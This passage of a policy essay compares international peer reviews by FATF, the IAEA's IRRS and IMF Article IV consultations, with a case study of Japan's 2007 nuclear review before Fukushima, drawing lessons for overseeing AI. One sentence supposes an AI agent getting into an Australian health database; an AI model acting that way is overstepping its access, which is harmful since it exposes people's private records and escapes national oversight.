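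Two thirds of the parties voting in 2014 agreed to hold a diplomatic conference on the proposal, and the same majority could have adopted it. But the parties chose to work by consensus, so a few opponents were enough to stop it. Diplomats named the United States and Russia as opponents in Reuters' *U.S. derails amendment to toughen nuclear safety pact*. One European diplomat said in elEconomista's *US, Europeans row over post-Fukushima nuclear safety step* that the critics saw it as "a matter of national sovereignty". The conference's president, Rafael Grossi, then Argentina's ambassador and later head of the IAEA, also warned against a "two tiered" system in which countries followed different rules. His concern had some basis, since an amendment binds only the states that ratify it.

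The conference met on 9 February 2015 and adopted the Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety instead. The IAEA's *Summary Report* (2015) contains the full text. The Declaration keeps much of the Swiss objective for new plants. For existing plants, governments promised regular safety assessments and improvements that are "reasonably practicable or achievable", a phrase that gives them considerable discretion. The Declaration is a political commitment and is not legally binding.

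Hans Wanner, the head of the Swiss regulator ENSI, said in Bloomberg's *Swiss Abandon Nuclear-Safety Push Amid U.S.-Russian Opposition* that without support from the major nuclear countries the goal of improving safety worldwide "wasn't achieved". In ENSI's own account, *International community adopts Swiss idea for improving nuclear power plant safety*, he called the result a success for Switzerland and for nuclear safety. Both assessments make sense, because Switzerland did not get a binding rule, but the parties promised to cover the Declaration's principles in their national reports. Each government therefore has to answer other governments' questions about a standard that it would not accept as law.

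### A legal duty to invite reviewers

The Council of the European Union's *Council Directive 2009/71/Euratom* (2009) requires member states to assess their own nuclear framework and regulator at least every ten years and to invite an international peer review. They do not have to use the IAEA, but two of its officials told NucNet in *The key role of the IAEA's Integrated Regulatory Review Service* that IRRS had become the "preferred choice".

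The Council of the European Union added two more duties in 2014. At least every six years, member states must assess their nuclear installations on one shared safety topic and invite all other member states to review the results. The first review, in 2017 and 2018, covered how operators manage ageing reactors, and governments then drew up national action plans, according to Euratom, the EU's nuclear community. After an accident that requires protective measures outside the site, the government must also invite a review without undue delay.

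EU law requires member states to invite reviewers, and the European Commission could take a state that never did so to court. The requirement does less to ensure that reviews are broad, because the review due every ten years need cover only "relevant segments" of the national framework. It also doesn't make the reviewers' recommendations binding.

### What the host controls

Outside the EU, a state can decide whether and when to request a review. The governments most likely to ask are confident enough to undergo one, or already plan reforms that a foreign report would help them push through. If a government would rather not know that its regulator is weak, that regulator may never appear in the IAEA's statistics.

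Countries also choose the scope of a mission. Britain's fourth mission, in October 2019, was its first with full scope and covered 15 regulatory bodies, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA completes first full-scope IRRS mission to the UK* (2019). The United States limited its 2010 mission to operating reactors because its Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) thought a full review would be too burdensome. When the NRC considered another mission, Gavrilas, the agency's senior staff official, gave the commissioners several options in *Integrated Regulatory Review Service Mission Scoping Results and Recommendation* (2024): everything, reactors, radioactive materials, or no mission. Gavrilas recommended materials only, which would fill most of the gaps left in 2010 but leave the world's largest fleet of reactors without a second full review.

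A country may narrow the scope of a review for reasons other than avoiding scrutiny. The host pays the team's travel costs. The IAEA has cut the number of self-assessment questions by 75%, but other countries told the NRC that a repeat mission took at least as much work as the first, partly because the questions, standards and national rules had changed since then. Many US states regulate radioactive materials themselves, and the board of the organisation that represents them advised against taking part because of the burden on their programmes.

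The IAEA does set some limits on the scope a country can choose. NRC staff also considered a mission focused on new technologies, such as small reactors and advanced fuels, but the IAEA said it could not support one because IRRS reviews whole types of facility against existing standards. Gavrilas left advanced reactors out of every option, partly because the IAEA had no standards written specifically for them.

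Nobody can compel a government to accept a follow-up mission either. Gavrilas described a follow-up as a requirement of every mission, but the IAEA only encourages governments to ask for one, and it can be delayed. Britain's follow-up team came in January 2024, more than four years after the first visit, according to the IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Follow-up Mission to the United Kingdom* (2024). If a government never asks, its recommendations stay open indefinitely, and the IAEA has no equivalent of the grey list.

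## How IMF Article IV consultations work

The IMF lends to countries in financial trouble, but it also reviews the economic policies of all 191 members, whether or not they borrow. These reviews, called Article IV consultations, cover public finances, interest rates, the exchange rate and the financial sector. An IRRS team comes only by invitation, but every government agreed to Article IV consultations when it joined the IMF, so IMF staff can expect most governments to receive them about once a year.

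### The duty to consult

The duty to consult comes from the IMF's Articles of Agreement, its founding treaty. Members rewrote Article IV after the system of fixed exchange rates collapsed in the early 1970s, and the new text took effect in 1978. It let each country choose its own exchange rate arrangements but made the IMF responsible for monitoring how countries used this freedom. Members must give the IMF the information it needs for this monitoring and consult with it on request.

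Members also promise to aim their policies at orderly growth with reasonably stable prices, and not to manipulate exchange rates to gain an unfair advantage. Apart from the ban on manipulation, these are mostly promises to try, and a government with a huge deficit can usually claim to be trying. A legal study, *The Fund shall oversee … the compliance of each member with its obligations*, finds it paradoxical that the treaty has the IMF oversee "compliance" through discussions and advice. In *IMF surveillance* (2018), the Bretton Woods Project, a group that monitors the IMF and the World Bank, explains that the consultation is mandatory for both sides but its recommendations are not binding.

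The duty to supply information is firmer. It also appears in Article VIII, and a 2003 IMF paper notes that the IMF can use remedies and sanctions against breaches, though it relies mainly on voluntary cooperation. In 2013 the Executive Board, which runs the IMF day to day, censured Argentina over inaccurate figures for inflation and growth.

The IMF's *Article IV Consultation Cycles* sets a normal interval of 12 months between consultations, with three months' grace. The IMF can extend this to up to 24 months, with the member's consent, if the country has no great weight in the world or regional economy, faces no particular risk and owes the IMF no more than 150% of its quota (the sum it subscribes as a member). Most countries with an IMF loan programme move to 24 months automatically, since staff already check their policies before the IMF pays out each instalment. If one of those checks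 falls behind schedule, the next consultation comes sooner.

A government can still refuse to cooperate. Argentina had no consultation between 2006 and 2016, and Venezuela had none for two decades after 2004.

### One consultation, from data request to summing-up

A small team of IMF economists follows each country all year. Before visiting for a consultation, the team asks the government for recent data and sends questions about its plans. It also writes a note setting out the advice it expects to give, and other IMF departments comment on the note before the team leaves Washington. Much of the IMF's internal debate therefore takes place before the visit.

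The visit usually lasts about two weeks. The economists spend most of it with the finance ministry and the central bank, and often meet regulators, banks, employers and unions as well. Before leaving, they tell the government their preliminary conclusions. The talks with Australia ended on 20 November 2025 (IMF, 2026).

Back in Washington, the team writes its report, which contains forecasts, an appraisal of the government's policies and the government's own views where they differ. The Board discussed the Australian report on 9 February 2026, less than 12 weeks after the talks ended, compared with 32 weeks for Austria's FATF report. Besides the report, the directors had an annex of background information, a staff note on events since it was written, and a statement by the alternate executive director for Australia, who speaks for the country on the Board.

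Other governments take part in the review at this point, through the Board. It has 25 directors for 191 members, and their votes depend on the size of the economies they represent, according to The Nation Thailand's *Road to Bangkok 2026* (2026). The largest members have a director each, and the others share one (Australia shares with South Korea and New Zealand, among others). The directors question the staff and comment on the country's policies. The chair then sums up, using words such as "some", "many" and "most" to show roughly how many directors held each view. The consultation has no pass or fail result for the directors to vote on. The government receives the summing-up, and the IMF sets the date by which the next consultation is due.

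If a case is uncontroversial, the directors may endorse the staff's appraisal without meeting. The IMF Board did this for the Slovak Republic in 2025, on a "lapse of time basis", meaning that no director asked for a discussion before the deadline. The other governments took part in that review only by not objecting.

### Differences from FATF and IRRS

| | FATF | IRRS | Article IV |
|---|---|---|---|
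| Who examines the country | Mainly officials from other members | Regulators from other countries, with IAEA staff | IMF staff |
| Where other governments come in | As assessors, and in the plenary | As reviewers | On the Board, once staff have finished the report |
| What starts a review | The plenary's timetable | The host's request | A treaty duty |
| Usual interval | 5 to 11 years | The host decides | 12 months |
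| Reference standard | 40 Recommendations | IAEA safety standards | Broad treaty obligations and staff's economic judgement |
| Result | Ratings, and possibly the grey list | Recommendations, suggestions and good practices | Advice and a summing-up |

Article IV consultations have no detailed reference standard, so an IMF economist, unlike an IRRS reviewer, can recommend a change without citing an unmet requirement. The economist only has to persuade colleagues that a policy is unwise. This lets staff warn about dangers that no rule anticipates, which would be valuable in AI, where agreed standards will probably lag behind the technology. But it also makes the advice depend on whether staff's economic views are sound.

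### What staff missed before 2008

In 2001 the IMF set up an Independent Evaluation Office to judge its work without direction from its management. The office's *IMF Performance in the Run-Up to the Financial and Economic Crisis* (2011) found that staff had given few clear warnings when they reviewed the world's economies in 2004–07, the years before the financial crisis.

The foreword by the IMF Independent Evaluation Office describes the IMF's message as overconfident about large financial institutions. Staff endorsed the practices of the main financial centres and played down the risks of housing booms and new financial products and the need for stronger regulation. Their views on American finance usually matched those of the US Federal Reserve. They suggested that countries with more cautious banks, such as Germany and Canada, could learn from the American and British approach, though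 Canada's banks came through the crisis better than almost any other country's. In 2007 staff were still upbeat about Iceland, whose banks had grown to nearly ten times the size of its economy and would collapse the following year.

Raghuram Rajan, then the IMF's chief economist, warned in 2005 that financial innovation might have made the world riskier, but his warning had little effect on the IMF's main reports. The evaluators blamed this largely on groupthink. Most staff thought a major crisis in a large advanced economy was unlikely, they had little incentive to voice contrary views, and internal reviewers of drafts failed to connect problems that different departments had noticed.

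Large members received gentler treatment for several reasons. After the Asian financial crisis of the late 1990s, the IMF began regularly checking for vulnerable countries, but it left out the advanced economies. Its country teams found it hard to challenge central banks that had far more economists and better data. Some staff told the evaluators that they could criticise the IMF's largest shareholders only up to a point. The evaluators concluded only that political constraints may have had some effect.

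Stronger protection for IMF staff would help if they were afraid of Washington, but not if they sincerely agreed with the Federal Reserve, because then they would have written much the same reports with perfect independence. It would be unfair to expect the IMF to have predicted the crisis, since most private forecasters missed it too. But an outside review is supposed to provide a second opinion, and the IMF mostly repeated American officials' own views.

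### Compulsory financial reviews and effects abroad

One remedy was a change to the Financial Sector Assessment Program (FSAP), which the IMF and the World Bank had launched in 1999. Its specialists study a country's banks, markets and financial regulators in much more depth than an annual consultation allows. Countries took part voluntarily, and the United States did not complete its first assessment until 2010, after the crisis. That September the Board made a stability assessment compulsory every five years for the 25 jurisdictions whose financial sectors mattered most to global stability.

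The Board extended the list to 29 jurisdictions in 2013 and to 47 in 2021, according to the IMF's *Mandatory Financial Stability Assessments under the FSAP*. The list includes the United States, China, Japan and the UK, but also Luxembourg, because the method weighs cross-border financial links as well as size. The IMF states that 33 of the jurisdictions need an assessment every five years and the other 15 every ten, which adds up to 48 rather than 47. The Financial Stability Board's *Participation in the Financial Sector Assessment Program* puts the five-year group at 32, which fits the total better.

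IMF staff assess the financial sectors of advanced economies on their own and those of other countries jointly with the World Bank. The IMF's *Financial Sector Assessment Program* describes a core team of at least five or six people, who send questionnaires two months ahead and visit for about two weeks. They calculate how banks would cope with a severe shock, often using the national supervisor's figures for individual banks. The team does not share those figures even with the Executive Board, and its results refer to the banks as "Bank A" and "Bank B". Reviewers of AI oversight could handle developers' test results in the same way if the national authority had collected them.

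The recommendations from these assessments are advisory too, but later Article IV teams must report to the Board on what the country has done about them.

The other main change was the Integrated Surveillance Decision, which the Board adopted on 18 July 2012 (IMF, 2012). It allows staff to use an Article IV consultation to examine how a country's policies could destabilise the world economy, even if they pose little threat to the country itself. The decision only encourages governments to consider these effects, so members took on no new obligations. *The IMF's ISD*, a background paper for the evaluation office, judges it a compromise that improved the reviews but did not put the IMF at the centre of international economic cooperation. Reviewers of AI oversight would need at least this much scope, because American oversight could meet every American requirement and still fail to stop an AI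 agent that gets into an Australian health database.

### Recent evaluations

Staff have since become blunter with large members, at least in their written reports. *The IMF’s policy advice needs a louder voice* (Mühleisen, 2026) quotes the 2026 report on the United States, in which staff projected government debt of 140% of GDP by 2031 and called the country's finances "a growing global stability risk". The 2026 report on China was similarly direct about the country's exchange rate. Mühleisen, a former IMF official, complains that neither finding appeared in the managing director's main speech before that spring's meetings or in the IMF's flagship report on the world economy. Mühleisen also wants regular surveys asking staff whether internal review weakens their messages.

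Poorer countries may have the opposite complaint. The Bretton Woods Project's *IEO’s fiscal policy evaluation highlights serious flaws in IMF surveillance* (2026) summarises a December 2025 study by the evaluation office of the IMF's advice on taxes, spending and debt. Staff generally gave advanced economies advice that balanced controlling debt against supporting the economy, but with poorer members they often put cutting deficits first. Some difference is reasonable because rich countries can usually borrow more cheaply, but without a common standard it is hard for outsiders to tell prudent advice from unequal treatment.

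The same study found that staff had not consistently applied the IMF's 2021 review of its surveillance, which called for more attention to issues such as climate change and inequality where they affect a country's stability. A new review began in 2025. Its aims, according to the IMF's *2026 Comprehensive Surveillance Review*, include shorter, more focused Article IV reports and a way to decide which newer topics staff should cover. In a speech published in July (IMF, 2026), the IMF's strategy director, Christian Mumssen, said the review emphasizes scenarios, so that governments receive advice on what to do if the main forecast turns out wrong. That is a sensible response to 2008, when staff relied mostly on a single forecast.

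The review also followed criticism from the IMF's largest shareholder, the United States, as the Bretton Woods Committee's *Read Our New Backgrounder on IMF Surveillance and the Upcoming Review* (2026) notes. US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent complained in 2025 that the IMF spent too much time on climate and gender. A powerful member can influence reviews both by softening the findings on its own policies and by changing what reviewers examine in every country.

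### What the other two reviews lack

IMF economists usually visit a country about once a year and follow developments there between visits, so they can ask about problems that nobody had thought of the previous time. Annual reviews would suit AI better than the long gaps between FATF or IRRS reviews, because a national authority that could competently test last year's models may not have the staff or access to test this year's.

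Because IMF members have a standing duty to consult, others can see when they avoid it. Argentina and Venezuela both missed consultations that were due, whereas a government that never invites an IRRS team misses no deadline. The IMF can also ask for a consultation at any time, while FATF waits for a country's turn.

A permanent expert staff is less clearly an advantage. Permanent reviewers get to know a country, can compare it with others and can keep confidential data under one set of rules. Governments with only a handful of people able to evaluate AI models would also not have to lend them for reviews. But the IMF's staff had these advantages in 2007 and still gave few clear warnings of the financial crisis. They had similar training, worked for the same managers and depended on the organisation for their careers, whereas a visiting official can go home after an unpopular report. A permanent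 AI staff might be even more uniform, since it would have to recruit from the few companies and institutes whose work it was examining. Each team could include a few officials from other governments, who would have less reason to agree with the permanent staff.

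## Japan's 2007 nuclear review and the Fukushima accident

In June 2007, ten senior regulators from nine countries spent six days in Japan on one of the first IRRS missions, reviewing the agency that oversaw the country's nuclear power plants. Less than four years later, on 11 March 2011, an earthquake sent tsunami waves into one of those plants, Fukushima Daiichi, owned by the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). The IAEA's *The Great East Japan Earthquake Expert Mission* (2011) reported that the waves were over 14 metres high, while the plant's defences could withstand only 5.7 metres. The water knocked out almost all the plant's electricity. Fuel overheated in three reactors, explosions wrecked parts of the site and radioactive material escaped.

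In 2007, the IAEA's reviewers came close to approving the arrangement for the independence of Japan's nuclear regulator. Their report gives little support to the usual account, in which the IAEA warned Japan that its regulator was not independent and Japan ignored the warning. The Japan Times' *Time to give nuke watchdog teeth* (2011) repeated that account three months after the Fukushima accident, stating that the IAEA had given Japan "the same advice in 2007".

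### Who regulated nuclear power

Japan's trade ministry, METI, both promoted nuclear power and regulated it. METI's Agency for Natural Resources and Energy (ANRE) planned the country's energy supply and managed nuclear policy. In 2001 the government set up the safety regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), within ANRE. The METI minister signed reactor licences. Many NISA officials were METI recruits who could expect to move to another part of the ministry after about three years.

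The Nuclear Safety Commission (NSC), in the prime minister's Cabinet Office, checked NISA's licensing reviews a second time and wrote the technical guides that NISA used as criteria. The Japan Nuclear Energy Safety Organization carried out some of the inspections. According to the IAEA's *Historical Development of the Governmental, Legal and Regulatory Framework for Nuclear Safety*, the government had reorganised the system after an accident at a fuel plant in Tokaimura killed two workers in 1999, and again after it emerged in 2002 that TEPCO had falsified safety records. The system was therefore young and still changing when the 2007 reviewers examined it, and they praised Japan for its readiness to learn from incidents.

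### What the reviewers wrote

The IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) to Japan* (2007) addresses independence in one suggestion. It states that "NISA is effectively independent from ANRE", as IAEA requirements demanded, and adds that "This situation could be reflected in the legislation more clearly in future." Because the reviewers had judged that Japan met the requirement, IRRS rules left them no basis for a recommendation, and they suggested only that the law describe the existing arrangement more clearly.

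The reviewers' judgement of NISA's independence covered only ANRE. They noted that METI itself promoted nuclear energy and that NISA's authority came from the METI minister, but they accepted that the law required the minister to put safety first if safety and promotion conflicted. They did not explain how anyone outside the ministry could tell whether the minister had done so.

Some of the other findings were firmer. The table's last column draws on later IAEA accounts of the situation when the tsunami struck.

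| Subject | Advice in 2007 | Type of finding | Situation in March 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Express NISA's independence from ANRE more clearly in law | Suggestion | NISA was still part of METI |
| NISA and the NSC | Clarify their roles, especially in writing safety guides | Recommendation | The roles were still unclear |
| Inspectors' access | Let inspectors inspect, interview people and see documents at any time | Recommendation | The law still restricted inspections to set periods |
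| Accidents more severe than a plant's design allows for | Continue developing a systematic approach | Suggestion | Operators' precautions were still voluntary |
| Operators' ten-yearly safety reviews | Have operators send NISA a summary of their conclusions | Suggestion | Operators still did not have to submit the results |
| Staffing | Work out the minimum staff needed, and reconsider how often officials change jobs | Recommendation and suggestion | Officials still moved every two to three years |

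The team made 10 recommendations and 18 suggestions and identified 17 good practices. The executive summary was reassuring. Its three main findings were that Japan had a comprehensive legal framework, that NISA played a major part in developing it, and that work was under way to improve relations between NISA, the industry and others. The list of five priorities included the confusion between NISA and the NSC, but not inspectors' access, severe accidents or independence.

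One of those priorities was for NISA to have franker relations with industry, based on mutual respect. The reviewers had the impression that NISA tended to overrule operators instead of listening to them. Critics later accused NISA of being too close to the industry, but the reviewers had worried partly about the opposite. Both criticisms could be right, since a regulator can be overbearing about paperwork and still leave the expensive safety decisions to the company.

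### The return visit that did not happen

No IRRS team returned to Japan before the accident. In June 2011 the IAEA fact-finding team called for a follow-up to the 2007 mission. In *Requirement for Qualification and Expertise of Nuclear Regulatory Body*, a commentary first published in Japanese in 2011, Morimoto and Sawada (2021) complained that the government had still not applied for one. An IAEA team did go to Japan in early 2008, but it went to examine earthquake damage at TEPCO's Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant, following up an earlier inspection there (World Nuclear News, *Follow-up IAEA mission publishes findings*, 2008). The IRRS team had also visited the plant a few weeks before the earthquake.

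Nobody at NISA had to explain to foreign colleagues why the law on inspections had not changed, because there was no second visit. The people who had dealt with the reviewers were also leaving their posts. Kenkichi Hirose, who opened the mission as NISA's director general, had a successor by July 2007, five months before the IAEA issued the final report. Another director general took over in 2009. Morimoto and Sawada count six heads of NISA between 2001 and 2011, and contrast this with the United States and France, where members of the regulator's governing body serve five or six years.

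NISA made some changes. In January 2009 a ministerial order made inspections more flexible, as the reviewers had suggested, but the IAEA later attributed the change to lessons from another record-falsification scandal. The reviewers may have helped, but there is little evidence of it.

### What the inquiries concluded

After the accident, the IAEA described its 2007 advice in stronger terms. Its fact-finding team wrote in June 2011 that NISA's independence was not clear in how Japan had organised its response, and that the 2007 mission had "already highlighted" this point. This is only narrowly true, because the 2007 reviewers wanted the law to show NISA's independence more clearly but did not doubt that it existed. Philippe Jamet, deputy leader of the 2011 team, had given the IAEA's closing remarks at the final meeting in 2007. The 2007 reviewers may have been franker in conversation than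 on paper, but outsiders cannot check this.

In 2012, an independent commission appointed by the Diet, Japan's parliament, called the accident man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO. It also described Japan's nuclear laws as a patchwork, "outdated relative to those of other countries and, in some cases, obsolete". The 2007 reviewers had found the same laws comprehensive, though complicated.

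The IAEA's Director General published a report on the accident in 2015, supported by five technical volumes. *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident*, Technical Volume 2, quotes the 2007 sentence on independence but concludes that, "in retrospect", NISA clearly lacked the necessary legal independence because it answered to a minister who was also responsible for promoting nuclear energy. The 2007 reviewers had described the same chain of command in their report, so they had this information but judged it differently. This may be because "effectively independent" is a loose enough standard for a regulator to meet while inside the ministry it needs independence from.

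The same authors conclude that before the accident Japan had the organisations and systems it needed to meet IAEA standards, but they worked badly in practice. They point to limits on inspections and enforcement, NISA's inability to compel operators to upgrade their plants, and difficulties with staffing and training. Some of these are faults in the law rather than in how it was applied, so the conclusion seems generous. It also rests partly on the 2007 review, so the IAEA was using its own earlier judgement as evidence.

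### What a review of the regulator could have caught

An IRRS team would not normally recalculate the tsunami height assumed for a single power station. TEPCO's original licence for Fukushima Daiichi assumed a maximum tsunami of 3.1 metres. The company voluntarily raised its estimate in 2002, but the licence stayed the same. In 2006 NISA asked all operators to reassess their earthquake and tsunami risks under a new guide, and TEPCO had not finished by the time of the accident. A new method applied between 2007 and 2009 produced an estimate of around 15 metres, according to a press report carried by ICSF, an organisation that supports fishing communities. The 2007 reviewers could hardly have known that figure, and their report does not mention tsunamis. To find the error, Japan would have needed a separate review of the hazards at that site.

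The reviewers could, however, have asked why TEPCO was free to take so long. The reassessment was voluntary, and NISA could not legally order improvements at existing plants on matters covered by the standards in their licences. The 2006 guide contained no specific criteria for reassessing tsunami hazards. Operators' estimates of the chance of a severe accident covered equipment failures and human errors but not earthquakes or floods. The reviewers could have found all these weaknesses in the national regime by reading documents and interviewing officials in Tokyo.

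In February 2007, a preparatory team asked NISA how it obtained safety upgrades at operating plants, including cases where a revised earthquake guide suggested that old safety margins were too small. Yet the final report contains no recommendation or suggestion about NISA's power to order such upgrades.

The 2007 team also looked at the safety reviews that operators had to carry out every ten years. Contrary to IAEA guidance, these reviews did not re-examine a plant's design or the natural hazards it faced. The team asked for the results in a single report, but overlooked this larger gap and concluded that "all important safety elements receive regularly due attention". It may have missed the gap because of the standards it used. The team listed eight IAEA documents as its main references, on subjects such as the organisation of regulators, inspections and management, but not the IAEA's guide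 to periodic safety reviews. The 2015 volume compared Japanese practice with that guide and found the gap. It argued that a more rigorous approach would have given TEPCO and NISA a formal way to reconsider the hazards.

The reviewers noticed that Japan had no legal requirements for severe accidents, which it considered so unlikely that it let operators decide how to prepare. One relevant danger was a long loss of electricity. Morimoto and Sawada note that the Japanese guide considered blackouts of only about 30 minutes, whereas after the United States tightened its rules in 1988, all American plants became able to cope for more than four hours. They think a stricter rule would not necessarily have prevented the accident but would have helped the operators respond. The reviewers advised NISA to "continue to develop" its approach, which conveyed little urgency. According to the 2015 volume,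 this advice led to no effective action.

The scope Japan chose for the mission covered nuclear power plants but not radiation protection, and emergency preparedness was not among the eight review areas.

### The new regulator and the reviews of 2016 and 2020

In September 2012 Japan replaced NISA and the NSC with one body outside METI, the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA). In July 2013 the NRA issued stricter rules that required operators to plan for a tsunami larger than any on record at their site and to install equipment for severe accidents. From December 2013 operators also had to submit the results of their periodic safety reviews. Japan made these changes before the next IRRS team arrived, so they resulted mainly from the accident and the domestic inquiries.

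The second mission came in January 2016, more than eight years after the first. The IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Mission to Japan* (2016) lists a much wider scope, including research reactors, radioactive waste, radiation sources and emergency preparedness. Jamet led a team of 19 experts from 17 countries and five IAEA staff, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The team concluded that the NRA had "demonstrated independence and transparency" but needed stronger technical skills, World Nuclear News reported in *IAEA praises reform of Japan's nuclear regulator* (2016).

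A slide presentation by the Nuclear Regulation Authority reports that its review produced 13 recommendations, 13 suggestions and two good practices. NISA had received 17 good practices. The IAEA warns against using such totals to measure a regulator or compare countries, and the two missions differed in scope. Even so, a comparison based on good practices alone would have favoured NISA, which Japan abolished.

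The team found that the inspection problem remained. Jamet told reporters that the law was complex and rigid, and that "inspectors should be allowed to go where they want". Claims Journal (2016) reported that Masakazu Shima, a Japanese regulator who assisted the team, said the 2007 mission had raised the same issue and Japan had never acted on it. This time, Insurance Journal (2016) reported, the NRA responded within days of the IAEA submitting its final report, announcing in April that it would revise the law, nearly double its inspection staff and send some inspectors to the United States for training.

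A follow-up team arrived in January 2020, four years after the main mission. It found that Japan had strengthened its inspections and recommended further work on protecting workers from radiation and on transport safety, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA notes strengthened safety inspections in Japan*.

### Did the review fail, or did the government?

The restrictions on inspectors' access are the best evidence against the government. In 2007 the reviewers identified the problem, explained how to fix it and issued their strongest type of finding, but Japan left the restrictions in place. When another team made much the same point in 2016, the NRA promised a new law within months. By then Japan had suffered a nuclear disaster and had a regulator that wanted more power. The IAEA had no way to create that pressure in 2007, and a more strongly worded report might not have made much difference.

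The reviewers are mainly to blame for the failure on independence. They found that NISA met the standard, so the government can't fairly be accused of ignoring a warning. Their finding may even have done harm, because any official who wanted to keep NISA inside METI could quote a panel of foreign regulators. AI oversight faces the same risk. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, is part of the government department that promotes the country's AI industry, and reviewers would have to decide how much that matters before anything had gone wrong.

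Responsibility for the severe-accident finding is the hardest to divide between the reviewers and the government. The reviewers noticed the gap but described it so mildly that a busy official could reasonably have put off dealing with it. The government, however, did not need the review to know that other countries had stricter rules. More forceful advice might have helped people inside Japan who already wanted stricter rules, since they could have cited it to METI and TEPCO.

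Morimoto and Sawada describe a case that went better. In 1992 a valve opened by accident at Sweden's Barsebäck plant, and debris partly blocked the pumps that would have cooled the reactor in an emergency. Swedish regulators had not considered this when they approved the plant, and neither had regulators elsewhere. The head of the Swedish regulator, who had worked on the original safety review, asked the government for an international panel to examine the agency's competence. The panel found the regulator's work good but many of its procedures undocumented, and the agency then developed a proper quality management system. Missing documentation was much easier to fix than Japan's problem, because the Swedish regulator could write down its procedures, while NISA could not move itself out of METI.

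## Whether reviews change what states do

Japan kept its restrictions on nuclear inspectors for nine years after foreign reviewers advised lifting them, but one country's record cannot show how governments usually respond to a review. Researchers have therefore compared many countries, most often in FATF's system. They may study whether governments change their laws, whether officials and companies then behave differently, or whether the harm itself, such as bribery or money laundering, becomes less common. A good result on one of these questions is weak evidence about the others, because a law can go unenforced and even a well-enforced law may do little to reduce crime.

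The main difficulty in judging the effect of reviews is that governments might have made the same changes without them. Nearly every country belongs to the network of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which leaves researchers few unreviewed countries to compare with the rest. Governments that invite a team from the International Atomic Energy Agency's Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) are probably keener than average to improve their regulators.

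### Changes in the law

FATF (2022) took stock of its fourth round of evaluations, which began in 2013, once it had reports on 120 of the 205 jurisdictions in its network. It put technical compliance at 76%, up from 36% in 2012. In its summary, FATF describes this as the share of countries that had satisfactorily implemented its 40 Recommendations, but in the note to its chart, it describes an average of ratings. If the note is correct, a typical country had one of the top two grades on about 30 of the 40. FATF also revised the Recommendations in 2012, so the two figures may not be fully comparable.

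FATF credits its evaluations and follow-up for the increase. The overall figure can't prove this, but the ratings on Recommendation 1 support it. This recommendation requires countries to assess their own risks of money laundering and terrorist financing. Just over half of the 120 jurisdictions had a satisfactory rating on it when assessors first reported, and 75% had one after follow-up. Both figures cover the same countries under the same standard, a few years apart.

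The timing of countries' risk assessments also suggests that reviews influence what states do. FATF examined 59 reports and found that nearly two thirds of the countries had completed their assessment in the year before the visit. For more than half of the countries, it was their first. The approaching visit is the only obvious explanation for that timing. Because they finished so late, governments often had no time to act on the findings before the assessors arrived.

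Public listing seems to speed up legislation too. The political scientist Julia Morse found in 2019 that countries on FATF's lists made terrorist financing a crime sooner than unlisted countries, and that the difference was greater for countries with closer ties to foreign banks. In *FATF blacklists don’t work the way you think they do*, Case-Ruchala and Nance (2020) dispute another part of Morse's work but not this finding.

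By 2022 FATF had publicly identified more than 80 jurisdictions with serious deficiencies, and over 60 of them had made enough changes to leave the process. Some countries have left and been listed again. *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026) includes a record of past listings, in which Panama appears in 2000, 2014 and 2019, and Nigeria in 2001, 2010 and 2023. FATF's standards and listing rules changed over those years, so a second listing does not prove that a country abandoned its reforms, but it suggests that leaving the list is weak evidence of lasting improvement.

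The nuclear reviews have the opposite pattern. IRRS follow-up teams close most findings, but many of those left open need a new law or a bigger budget, whereas under FATF new laws are the easy part. This may be because an IRRS report goes mainly to a regulator, while FATF's president writes to a minister, and the finance ministry has its own reasons to worry about the grey list.

### Changes in practice

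FATF rates countries much lower on effectiveness than on their laws. In the 2022 report, only 21% of effectiveness ratings were high or substantial, with 43% for FATF's own members and 14% for members of its regional bodies. The gap between laws and effectiveness was especially wide for rules on who really owns a company, which matter because criminals often hide behind shell companies. While 52% of countries had adequate laws on this, only 9% were applying them effectively.

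The figures do not show that laws have improved much faster than results. FATF began scoring effectiveness only in the fourth round, so there is no earlier score to compare with the 21%. The report also updates the legal ratings to include progress made at follow-up but leaves the effectiveness ratings as they were in the original evaluation, which could have been several years earlier. Part of the gap therefore comes from comparing newer ratings with older ones.

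Recommendation 1 allows a fairer comparison of laws with effectiveness, because FATF published its original ratings as well as the updated ones. Among members of the regional bodies, 42% had a satisfactory law when they were evaluated, and 70% had one after follow-up. In the original evaluations, 19% were effective at understanding their risks and acting on them. The gap at evaluation was therefore 23 percentage points, less than half the 51 points found by using the updated legal ratings. Among FATF's own members, 76% had satisfactory laws when assessors first reported and 82% were effective, so there was almost no gap.

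Poorer countries tend to have fewer investigators and less data, which probably explains some of this difference between FATF's members and the rest. But rich countries also struggle to catch criminals. FATF found that money laundering prosecutions were rare in most countries, particularly in complex or cross-border cases, and that authorities recovered a tiny fraction of criminal proceeds. It also said many countries still took a "tick box" approach to passing laws. The current round of evaluations puts more weight on effectiveness, so its results should eventually show whether practice is improving, though changes in the method will make them harder to compare with earlier results.

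### How much a grey listing costs

FATF has no power to fine a country or restrict its banks. Morse argues that private companies do the enforcing instead, and calls this market enforcement. Banks and investors treat a listing as a warning and pull back from the country to protect themselves, and the government reforms to get them back. A review of Morse's book in Lawfare says FATF came to rely on banks as an unlikely source of enforcement.

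The way banks screen payments makes the argument plausible. Many use software that sorts countries by risk and flags payments involving the riskier ones for staff to check further. According to Lagarda and Verastegui, banks typically update these categories when FATF publishes its list. Extra checks make each payment slower and more expensive, and a foreign bank may decide that a small country's business is no longer worth the trouble. FATF says that grey-listing does not call for extra checks, but it can't stop banks from making them.

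Selection and anticipation make the damage from a listing hard to measure. Selection is a problem because FATF lists countries with weak financial controls, and these often have other weaknesses, such as poor courts, that would put investors off anyway. A simple comparison with unlisted countries would attribute all of the lost investment to the list. Anticipation is a problem because the assessors leave the country many months before the plenary discusses their report, so investors can see a listing coming and may withdraw some money early. Comparing the months just before and just after the listing would then miss part of the damage, because investment had already fallen.

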